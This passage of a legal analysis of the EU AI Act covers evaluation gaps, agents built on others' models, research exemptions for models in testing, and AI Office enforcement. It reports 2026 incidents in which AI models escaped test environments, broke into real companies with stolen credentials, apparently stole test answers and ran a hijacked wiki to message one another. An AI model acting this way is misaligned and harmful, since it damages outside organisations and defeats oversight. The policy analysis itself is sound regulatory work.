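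Samwald and colleagues anticipated this problem in the Code, listing a model's ability to recognise when it is being evaluated as a source of risk. They also require state-of-the-art methods to minimise deception during tests, and expect results to hold outside the test environment. These requirements are sound, but current methods may not be good enough to meet them. Closer monitoring after release is the natural fallback, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening too. A company that takes the Code seriously would widen its safety margin, though the Code lets the company decide by how much.

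### The agent between the two layers

Even a perfect evaluation of the model would not be an evaluation of every agent that other firms build on it. The safety chapter applies to providers of models, not systems. Whether anyone has to assess the agent depends on its classification:

| | The agent is high-risk | The agent is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Model with systemic risk** | The model company assesses the model for systemic risks, and the agent company assesses the agent | The model company assesses the model for systemic risks, but nobody has to assess the agent |
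| **Ordinary GPAI model** | The agent company assesses the agent | Nobody has to assess either |

The top right-hand box is the important one for agents. Suppose a small firm uses one of the leading models to build the coding agent from the earlier example, which installs security updates on laptops and is not high-risk. The company that developed the model has to test it with the kinds of tools the company expects or knows about. But the company may not know that this agent has permission to change a million machines at once, or that the software meant to check each update first has a flaw.

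Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular agent's architecture, tools and surroundings. Under the Code, a model company has to monitor its model inside the systems that it provides or uses itself. It has to describe how the model fits into other firms' systems only as far as it knows this. It must also make it easier for those firms to report serious incidents, but the Code cannot oblige them to report. The gap is therefore smaller where one company makes both the model and the agent.

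The model provider's duty to mitigate systemic risks also depends on the size of the harm. If an agent deletes one company's customer records, the loss may ruin that company but still be far too small to be a systemic risk, so the duty does not cover it.

A defender of the Act can reply that it regulates most AI lightly on purpose, and that the model is the best place to deal with the worst dangers. Gardhouse and colleagues agree in part, because blocking prohibited content once, in the model, is more reliable than asking every agent developer to block it separately. The argument works for dangers that come from the model's own knowledge and skill, but it is much weaker for the coding agent, because no change to the model will repair the firm's faulty update checker or remove the permission to reach a million laptops.

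The Commission's draft guidelines would narrow the gap by treating many general agents as high-risk. They would not affect the coding agent, because its purpose is clear and is not on the high-risk list.

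## Placing on the market: whether the Act reaches models still in testing

The office agent can harm a job applicant only after an employer starts using it, but some models can do harm while they are still being tested. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and at least two of those models had never been on sale. Most product-safety duties begin when a product reaches the market, so lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to these tests.

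### Why product law starts at the sale

The Act ties its duties to two events. In the Act's definitions, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), *placing on the market* means making an AI system or a GPAI model available in the EU for the first time. *Putting into service* means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or a company's own use of the system in the EU, in either case for its intended purpose. Only systems can be put into service, so the duties for a GPAI model depend on whether its developer has placed it on the market.

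For ordinary goods, it makes sense to apply the rules only once a product is placed on the market. A toaster that catches fire before it is sold normally endangers only the manufacturer's own staff, whom workplace safety law already protects. A sale also gives inspectors a definite date by which the product had to comply. Applying the rules earlier would partly defeat their purpose, because engineers build prototypes to find faults and could hardly do so if every prototype had to be free of them.

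This approach assumes that a product reaches customers before it can affect anyone else. EU law does not always assume this. Laboratories that work with genetically modified micro-organisms, for example, must assess the risks and contain the organisms even if they never sell anything. A model that can get onto the internet by itself is more like those organisms than a household appliance, because it could affect outsiders before it is released to customers. The AI Act's drafters, however, started from rules for ordinary products.

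### What the Act leaves out

Article 2 contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts a system or model as long as it is developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity, rather than the model itself, until the system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Recital 25 connects this second exclusion with "product-oriented" research (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which describes most of what a commercial AI company does.

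The definition of a GPAI model, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*, similarly excludes models that developers are using for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Under Article 2(8), as reproduced by ETO, companies must still follow other EU law when they test, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase means a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For example, a hospital might try a diagnostic tool on its current patients. The procedure for such trials, in SpringLex's *Article 60*, covers high-risk systems and does not mention models.

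Under Recital 97, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a company that builds its own model into a system it sells has also placed the model on the market. The duties do not apply if the company uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But its next sentence repeats that the definition should not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. A powerful model that is still being tested fits both sentences, and much of the dispute is about which one prevails.

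### What happened in 2026

In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site from which programmers download software packages. Ruby Central, the organisation that runs it, suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI told the news agency AFP that its systems had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. It is unclear which models were involved or whether any of them was on sale. OpenAI did say that it was still investigating how its agents behave during training, which suggests unfinished models. (The company filed no formal report on the incident with the AI Office, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.)

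The July incident was more serious. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, with their usual safeguards reduced and no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took over part of OpenAI's own research network and used accounts at four other online services.

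Two models took part, mainly a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller role, although its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public data set. Fortune (2026) described only one of the two as unreleased on 22 July, so Sol was evidently available to the public by then.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. In each case, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

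Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials taken from it to go further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything. The research model was unreleased, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are product names, so their legal position would depend on whether each was already on the EU market at the time of the test.

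Google followed on 18 September with a statement that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, treating them as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). It is also unclear whether that model was on sale.

### The lifecycle reading and the release reading

The European Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks for each model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, so on this reading the duties begin long before anyone can buy the model.

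Some of the Act's text supports this reading. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A company may also have to notify the Commission before training ends if its model will reach the computation threshold. The Act calls the company a "provider" at that stage, before it has supplied the model to anyone. There is also a practical reason to start early, since OpenAI says one of its agents first gained forbidden internet access in late May, during training, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

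Some lawyers, by contrast, think the duties start only at release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests, and the lawyers in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) answer that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. Besides the exclusions, they can cite the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which defines a provider as a company that develops a model *and* places it on the market. The Commission also tells companies in *Scope and objectives* that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

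Recital 97 alone cannot outweigh these provisions, because the EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles, not to override their wording. The word "always" in the recital also comes straight after the exception for internal processes, so it most naturally means that systemic-risk models do not qualify for that exception, not that they lose the separate exclusion for research.

Uuk told MLex (2026) that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. Avoiding such a gap is a good reason to want the lifecycle reading, but it doesn't show that legislators enacted it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

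The models acted on real systems by accident, and neither company was running a real-world trial in the Act's sense, so the limit on real-world testing does not remove the exclusion. The case for applying that limit is stronger for Anthropic's tests than for OpenAI's, because Anthropic's test environment had an open connection from the start, whereas OpenAI's models had to break out. Even if a court did apply it, the company would have duties under Article 55 only if it were also the provider of a model on the market.

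The models also did not enter the market by escaping. In EU product law, making something available means supplying it to others in the course of a business, and nobody supplied these models to anyone, including Hugging Face, which was their victim.

### Four kinds of model

How much the disagreement matters depends on the model's history:

| Model | Release reading | Lifecycle reading |
|---|---|---|
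| Never released | Duties never start | Duties start with pre-training |
| Sold after testing | Duties start at release | Duties start with pre-training |
| New version of a model on sale | Duties apply if it counts as the same model | Duties apply |
| Used only inside the company | No duties while the use is research | Duties apply if the model has systemic risk |

OpenAI's research model is the hardest case for the Commission. A company that never releases a model never becomes its provider under the ordinary definition. Article 2(6) might also exempt the model, although building a prototype to learn how to make the next product is arguably not purely scientific research.

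The Commission's most promising argument may be that the research model is a version of a product on sale in the EU. The Commission's guidelines group models by training run, so the research model would count as a version of that product only if the two shared the same pre-training run.

The Commission may instead focus on the company's precautions before the break-in. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, and that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. But Article 55 applies to particular models, so the Commission would still have to connect any such failure to a model that the company has placed on the market.

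For a model that goes on sale after testing, the two readings differ mostly about timing. Once the company releases the model, it must have assessed the risks from developing it, and an escape during testing is plainly relevant to that assessment. The Commission could then ask what the company learned and what it changed. Under the release reading, though, the Commission could do nothing on the day of the escape, and a company could avoid these duties altogether by abandoning the model. Among the cases involving unreleased models, this one best supports the lifecycle reading, because the notification duty shows that at least one duty can begin before release. Supporters of the release reading can answer that legislators wrote an early start into the notification rule and could have done the same for the other duties.

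A new version of a model already on sale is much easier to bring within the Act, because Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before a model reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol would be an even simpler case if it was already on sale in the EU when its agents copied Hugging Face's data. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters, but these are separate software, and removing them does not produce a new model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. An incident caused only by a research model would be harder to bring within the reporting duty, because the Commission could not rely on Sol's release.

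Suppose an AI company has not released a model, but its engineers use it every day to write the software behind its chatbot. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts this as placing the model on the market, because the work is essential to a service the company provides to others. The Commission's 2024 answers on GPAI models went further for models with systemic risk, ruling out the internal-use exception entirely. The company also could not rely on the research exclusion by calling its engineers researchers, because under Recital 25 an AI system used as a research tool remains subject to the Act unless it was developed specifically and solely for scientific research.

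The lifecycle reading is therefore fairly strong for models that do a company's daily work. Its weakness is that both placing on the market and putting into service have to happen in the EU. If all the engineers work in California, it is hard to see how the company has done either, even though the model could reach a server in Paris as easily as one in San Francisco. The Commission's FAQ suggests a possible link to the EU, because it also counts internal processes that affect the rights of people there.

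The Commission told MLex that internal use, "such as the testing" at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. This is a very broad reading of internal use, because researchers evaluating a model are studying it. If studying a model counts as using it, Article 2(8) exempts little. Lagodinsky's complaint that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty" seems fair, since a company needs to know before a test which duties apply.

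The distinction between using a model for work and testing it will matter more if companies reserve their best models for internal use. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Mackenzie Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect AI developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

### When a product leaves its maker's control

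Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". A defender of the release reading could reply that product legislation was never meant to cover every harm. If a prototype car leaves a test track and hits a cyclist, the rules for approving new cars may not apply, but traffic law and negligence law do. Article 2(8) fits this view because it requires testing to comply with other EU law.

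Gori also compares the incidents with a product that has left its maker's control. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that this happened against its will. Gori asks whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent the harm. Examining the company's precautions suits these incidents better, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose the models, reduced the safeguards and gave them the task of attacking something, whereas a manufacturer cannot control somebody's decision to steal a toaster. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have made its incidents less likely.

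Other laws cover parts of the harm. Data protection law applies if an agent obtains personal data, and a company that suffers a break-in can sue for negligence under national law. Criminal law is less useful, because the EU's rules on attacks against information systems require intent, and nobody at the AI companies seems to have intended a real attack.

American reporting laws may not apply either. Arnold and Llerena examine the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which use the same four categories of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, in some cases more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They doubt that the Hugging Face incident meets every condition of the fourth category,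 and recommend that reporting laws focus less on release and more on models that the public cannot use.

The prototype car is therefore an imperfect comparison. Traffic law requires a car maker to meet certain conditions, including insurance, before it takes an unsold car onto the road. Negligence and data protection law can make an AI company pay for a break-in, but neither sets a standard for how securely the company must contain a model before testing whether it can break into computers.

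## Enforcement: who can act, with what powers and staff

Even where the AI Act's duties clearly apply, they protect people only if an authority can find out what a company did and make it change its practices. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), three kinds of authority have shared this work since 2 August 2026. The AI Office supervises GPAI models and some AI systems, national authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems the EU's institutions use.

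### Which authority supervises an agent

The AI Office's authority over AI systems comes from Article 75, which legislators rewrote in the Digital Omnibus. Under the final text (Council of the EU, 2026), the Office alone supervises a system if the same provider or corporate group developed both the system and the GPAI model inside it. National authorities still supervise four kinds of these systems: those related to the regulated products in Annex I, those for critical infrastructure, those for the administration of justice, and some that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

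The Office also supervises any system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August, which gives the Office another ground for supervising it.

For the office agent that ranks job applicants, the supervisor depends on who sells it and who uses it:

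| Situation | Model | Agent's provider | Employer using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model company sells the agent | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| An unrelated firm sells the agent | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| The model company uses its own agent to hire staff | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |

It makes sense for one body to examine both a model and an agent built by the same company, since a flaw in the model may appear only once it has tools. But two almost identical agents can have different supervisors only because one firm trained its own model and the other uses another company's. If the second firm later switches to its own model, the agent's supervisor changes too. Article 75 does not specify what happens when an agent combines its maker's model with another company's.

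It is also unclear who supervises an agent when an employer becomes its provider by changing its purpose. The model company developed both the model and the agent but is no longer the agent's provider. A national authority seems more likely to supervise the agent than the AI Office, although the authority would know much less about the model.

One bad shortlist can therefore involve two authorities. If the model company sold the agent, the AI Office would check whether the company had tested the agent properly, and a national authority would check whether the employer had followed the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this division to make it harder to intervene in time. They also consider serious incidents hard to attribute, because the harm may come from the model, the tools and the settings together.

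Under the Digital Omnibus, a national authority that suspects a provider supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months. This helps coordination somewhat, but the reply only has to state whether the Office intends to use its powers, and an agent's provider may have released several new versions by then. The delay does not matter yet for hiring agents, because the high-risk duties start in December 2027. Until then, authorities can enforce little against these agents beyond the transparency duties and the prohibitions.

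### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission's powers over GPAI models, which it exercises mostly through the AI Office, form a rough ladder:

1. The Commission can require a provider to supply its documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.
2. The Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page provides for access to the model and its source code.
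3. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can request measures to reduce it.
4. The Commission can request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page.
5. It can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains.

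A provider that does not comply with a request under Article 93 risks a fine, although the word "request" sounds voluntary. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding.

The power to evaluate models is stronger than it looks in the Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

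The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but it must consider whether they had contracts with any model provider in the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but some of the people who know these models best will have such contracts, because the Code of Practice makes providers bring in outside evaluators.

Read literally, Article 93 could let the Commission order a dangerous model off the market sooner than it could order a repair. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request a mitigation measure, such as a better filter, but the article sets no such condition for withdrawing the model. The clause on compliance measures covers only Articles 53 and 54, not the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. A court would probably expect the Commission to try a milder measure first if one would work, because EU law requires proportionality.

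In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent infringement, without waiting for a full evaluation. However, Articles 91 to 93 do not give it this power. A company could therefore argue in court that the Commission used a procedural regulation to give itself a power that legislators had not granted.

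For a provider with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The same provider could owe about €2.7 million a day (0.05 × €20 billion ÷ 365) until it obeyed an order about its agent. The total would pass €600 million after 219 days. Article 101, which governs fines for model providers, has no daily penalty, so the Office can put steadier pressure on a company over its agent than over the model inside it, even though the model may be more dangerous.

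### Recalling a model

On 11 September 2026, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

Recall was designed for goods that a buyer can return or stop using. It should work better for a model that runs only on its provider's servers than for a lift, because the provider can cut off every customer in the EU within minutes, while a lift company has to send an engineer to each building. But every agent that depends on the model would also stop working, including agents from firms that had done nothing wrong. That may make the Commission reluctant to use its recall power. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act expressly tasks authorities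 with responding to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, but leaves action against a model to the Commission's discretion.

A recall is much less effective for a model that people can download. The provider can remove the files from its website and tell users to stop using the model, but it cannot disable the copies on their computers. The Act also defines recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear what a provider would have to achieve when recalling a model.

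A recall would also have done little against the break-ins of 2026, even if the Commission had acted at once, because they happened in tests. Withdrawing a model from sale in Europe does not stop its maker from testing it elsewhere.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised another objection with Soares. A provider can tell the authorities it has fixed the problem, or that "they have shut down a model and are using a different one". Pandit thinks the more important question is which powers could prevent the next incident.

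The objection that a company can escape enforcement by replacing its model is serious but only partly right. The Commission treats all versions from the same training run as one model, so renaming a model does not make it a new one. A successor from a new training run has to meet the same duties, and the company can still be fined for what it did with the old model. But an order to withdraw one model does not stop the company from using the same careless test procedure on the next.

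Pandit suggests conditions that deal with the cause, such as limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Limiting access during tests seems a better remedy than recall, because none of the break-ins could have happened without a connection to outside systems. It would also cost the company less than losing the European market. The same condition would be much more drastic for a finished product, since an office agent without internet access could not compare hotel prices or look up a supplier.

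The Commission could ask for such limits as a mitigation measure after an evaluation, or accept them as a binding commitment. Whether it could impose them on an unreleased model depends on how the dispute about "placing on the market" is resolved.

### What the authorities have done so far

The Commission learned of the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims before the public did. On 31 July, Reuters quoted an official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission privately and that it would decide whether to follow up "more formally" (Foo, 2026).

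The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 model providers. Soares reports that the questions concerned protection against security threats, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission separately pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found the Office's approach before August very cooperative and thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

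OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. In November it asked the companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the new questions: how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

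As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not gone beyond asking questions by early December, four months after its powers took effect. It had announced no evaluation of a model, no request to restrict one and no fine. That pace is not especially slow for a case that may end up in court, and Article 92 generally requires the AI Office to ask for information before it evaluates a model for compliance. But a company can replace its leading model in four months, so enforcement is slow compared with the technology.

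Agents now also raise problems beyond security tests. At the 16 November meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside advisers, the AI Office proposed agents as one of two topics on which it might seek advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

### The incident that OpenAI did not report

Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents promptly to the AI Office. OpenAI filed no report after its agents got into the software site RubyGems in May 2026. Soares says the Act required one, but OpenAI might dispute that because the models involved may not have been on the market.

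OpenAI did file a report on another incident from the spring. Its agents had occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that OpenAI did not publicly confirm the incident until 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was on time.

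The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. It probably cannot fine a company for failing to report in May 2026. If a report was due and OpenAI had still not filed it after 2 August, the Commission could argue that the breach was continuing.

The larger difficulty is that the company involved decides whether an event counts as a serious incident, and if it files no report, the authority may not know that anything happened. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers and a complaints channel for firms that build on their models. Either might reveal an unreported incident, but only if someone outside the company's management knows about it and is willing to report it.

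### Thirty-six people

Published staff figures for the AI Office count different things. The lower figure, 36, covers the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one person for each provider that received a request in August.

Gardhouse and colleagues give the higher figure, 125 staff in late 2025 against a target of 140. This figure covers the whole AI Office, whose six units include one for robotics research and another for socially useful AI, so many of these people do not work on enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models almost entirely for risks from agents, has 30 staff for that narrower job.

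The AI Office's pay makes recruitment harder. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute, and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. The gap in take-home pay is somewhat smaller, because EU officials pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. But the UK institute offers much more even though it is also a public body.

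The Office also needs computing power, because evaluating an agent thoroughly means running it through long tasks many times. Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear plan for how the Office will get this computing power, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

Legislators responded in the Digital Omnibus by promising that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". The promise is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any posts. A more practical change lets the Office recover the full cost of its supervision from a company whose AI system breaks the rules. However, the Office can recover this money only after it has found a breach, and it needs staff to find one.

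### More staff or different rules?

The Commission maintains that its powers are sufficient. When reporters asked in September about calls for new safeguards, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares much the same about the legal powers, but added that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

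An open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government, is more critical. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised it, and two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with the rest of the ladder, up to removal from the market and fines. They also object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. (Gardhouse and Oueslati work for The Future Society, so their criticism and the letter's are not independent.)

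The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the letter mostly asks the Commission to use powers it already has. If a company reports that its model failed at every attempt to break into a network, Article 92 allows the Office to access the model and repeat the attempts. But the Office may not have enough people who can design these tests or enough computers to run them.

Asking what would still be wrong if the AI Office had ten times its present staff roughly separates the two kinds of failure. The Office could check far more test results, read the answers to its requests faster and examine several companies at once, which would resolve most of the letter's complaint about unverified claims. Part of the complaint would remain because the Act provides for evaluations in particular cases but, unlike medicines law, does not provide for a routine public check before every release.

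Extra staff could not retrieve downloaded copies of a model, correct the gaps in Article 93 or put two similar agents under the same supervisor. The Office would still depend mainly on the company for evidence from a laboratory in San Francisco, because its power to enter business premises applies only in the EU. And still nobody would have to assess the coding agent that updates a million laptops, because it would not be high-risk.

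The unreported incident fits neither category neatly. The Act requires companies to report such incidents and sets a fine for failing to do so, and a small team can ask one company why it sent no report. If the Commission concludes that OpenAI should have reported the incident and then takes no action, the explanation will be the lack of political backing that Benifei described.

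## Legal certainty for companies and for people harmed

OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and it is unclear whether the AI Act required it to. Doubt about such a basic duty is a problem of legal certainty, which the EU's Court of Justice treats as a general principle of EU law. This principle requires rules to be clear, precise and predictable enough for people to know their rights and duties and act on them. The Court applies it more strictly to rules that can cost people money.

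When the Court applied the principle of legal certainty in *Belgium v Commission* (2005), it accepted that any legal rule leaves some doubt, and asked whether people could still resolve that doubt with sufficient certainty. Vague terms such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy are therefore unlikely to make the AI Act invalid, but they make it harder and more expensive to follow. A company may be unsure what the text means, when it applies, or which other laws cover the same product. Someone harmed by an AI agent also needs to know whether anyone has to pay for the damage.

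### What the requirements mean

Harmonised standards are supposed to remove much of the doubt about the high-risk requirements. CEN and CENELEC put a draft out for public enquiry and later publish the standard. The Commission then checks it against the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies get the presumption of conformity only after that citation.

As of early December 2026, the quality management standard EN 18286 appears to be the only one to have completed these steps. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A company that follows the standard can rely on the presumption in areas such as documentation and internal controls,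 but not for its agent's accuracy or human oversight.

The draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, *prEN 18229-1*, went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late, according to its CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry, which gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took 94 days to go from adoption to citation. If the oversight standard is published on the forecast date and the Commission cites it as quickly, providers of hiring agents will have about three months to apply it before their duties begin on 2 December 2027.

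To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided that a draft standard with a positive enquiry can skip the final vote, in which case comments from the enquiry go into the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Companies may therefore have to design products around a first edition while the committee is already revising it.

Even the finished standards may not resolve much of the legal uncertainty about agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the drafts do not use "agent" as a category but do cover some of the features that make agents difficult. The risk management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, and the cybersecurity draft lists open-ended code execution as a risk. However, the most detailed research on attacks against agents came too late to be included in the cybersecurity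 draft.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard for Article 9, has no separate clause on agents. It requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider of the warehouse agent could use it to justify a limit of 0.10 systematically, but would not learn whether 0.10 was low enough. The draft also starts from the system's intended purpose, which the provider of a general agent would have trouble defining.

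Under ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, manufacturers also decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the industry has worked with it for years. But a notified body reviews that decision for many medical devices, while most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance.

If standards are still missing once the rules apply, a provider can legally sell a high-risk agent but will have to show compliance directly against the Act's wording. It can cite drafts and international standards as evidence of the state of the art. The Commission could also adopt "common specifications" to substitute for the missing standards. Unlike drafts and international standards, these create a presumption that a provider who follows them complies with the requirements they cover.

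Companies and the public also need access to the standards. In a 2024 case about toy safety standards, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. But standards bodies normally sell them, and Nannini and colleagues note that working drafts are confidential. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

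### When the requirements apply

The Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk duties a set time after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or on set final dates at the latest. By February 2026, governments were discussing fixed dates instead, and 21 of them sent written comments to the Council. Ireland called fixed extensions "essential to provide legal certainty". Denmark also supported fixed deadlines, but wanted guidance on the requirements at least six months before they applied. Finland warned that adding new prohibitions would delay the law, and that companies needed notice well before August 2026.

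The European Parliament and Council did fix the dates, but Finland had reason to worry because the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original duties were due to begin. Companies had expected the change for some time, and *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported the banks' relief in June. But a bank that stopped preparing then was relying on a law that was not yet in force.

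The recital on the new dates calls for support "in due time" but omits Denmark's six months. For example, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) provides some evidence of how companies had prepared. It draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The researchers chose participants for their variety, so the study cannot show how common each view is. Legislators set the new dates after the study, so it shows the uncertainty they were responding to but not the effect of their response.

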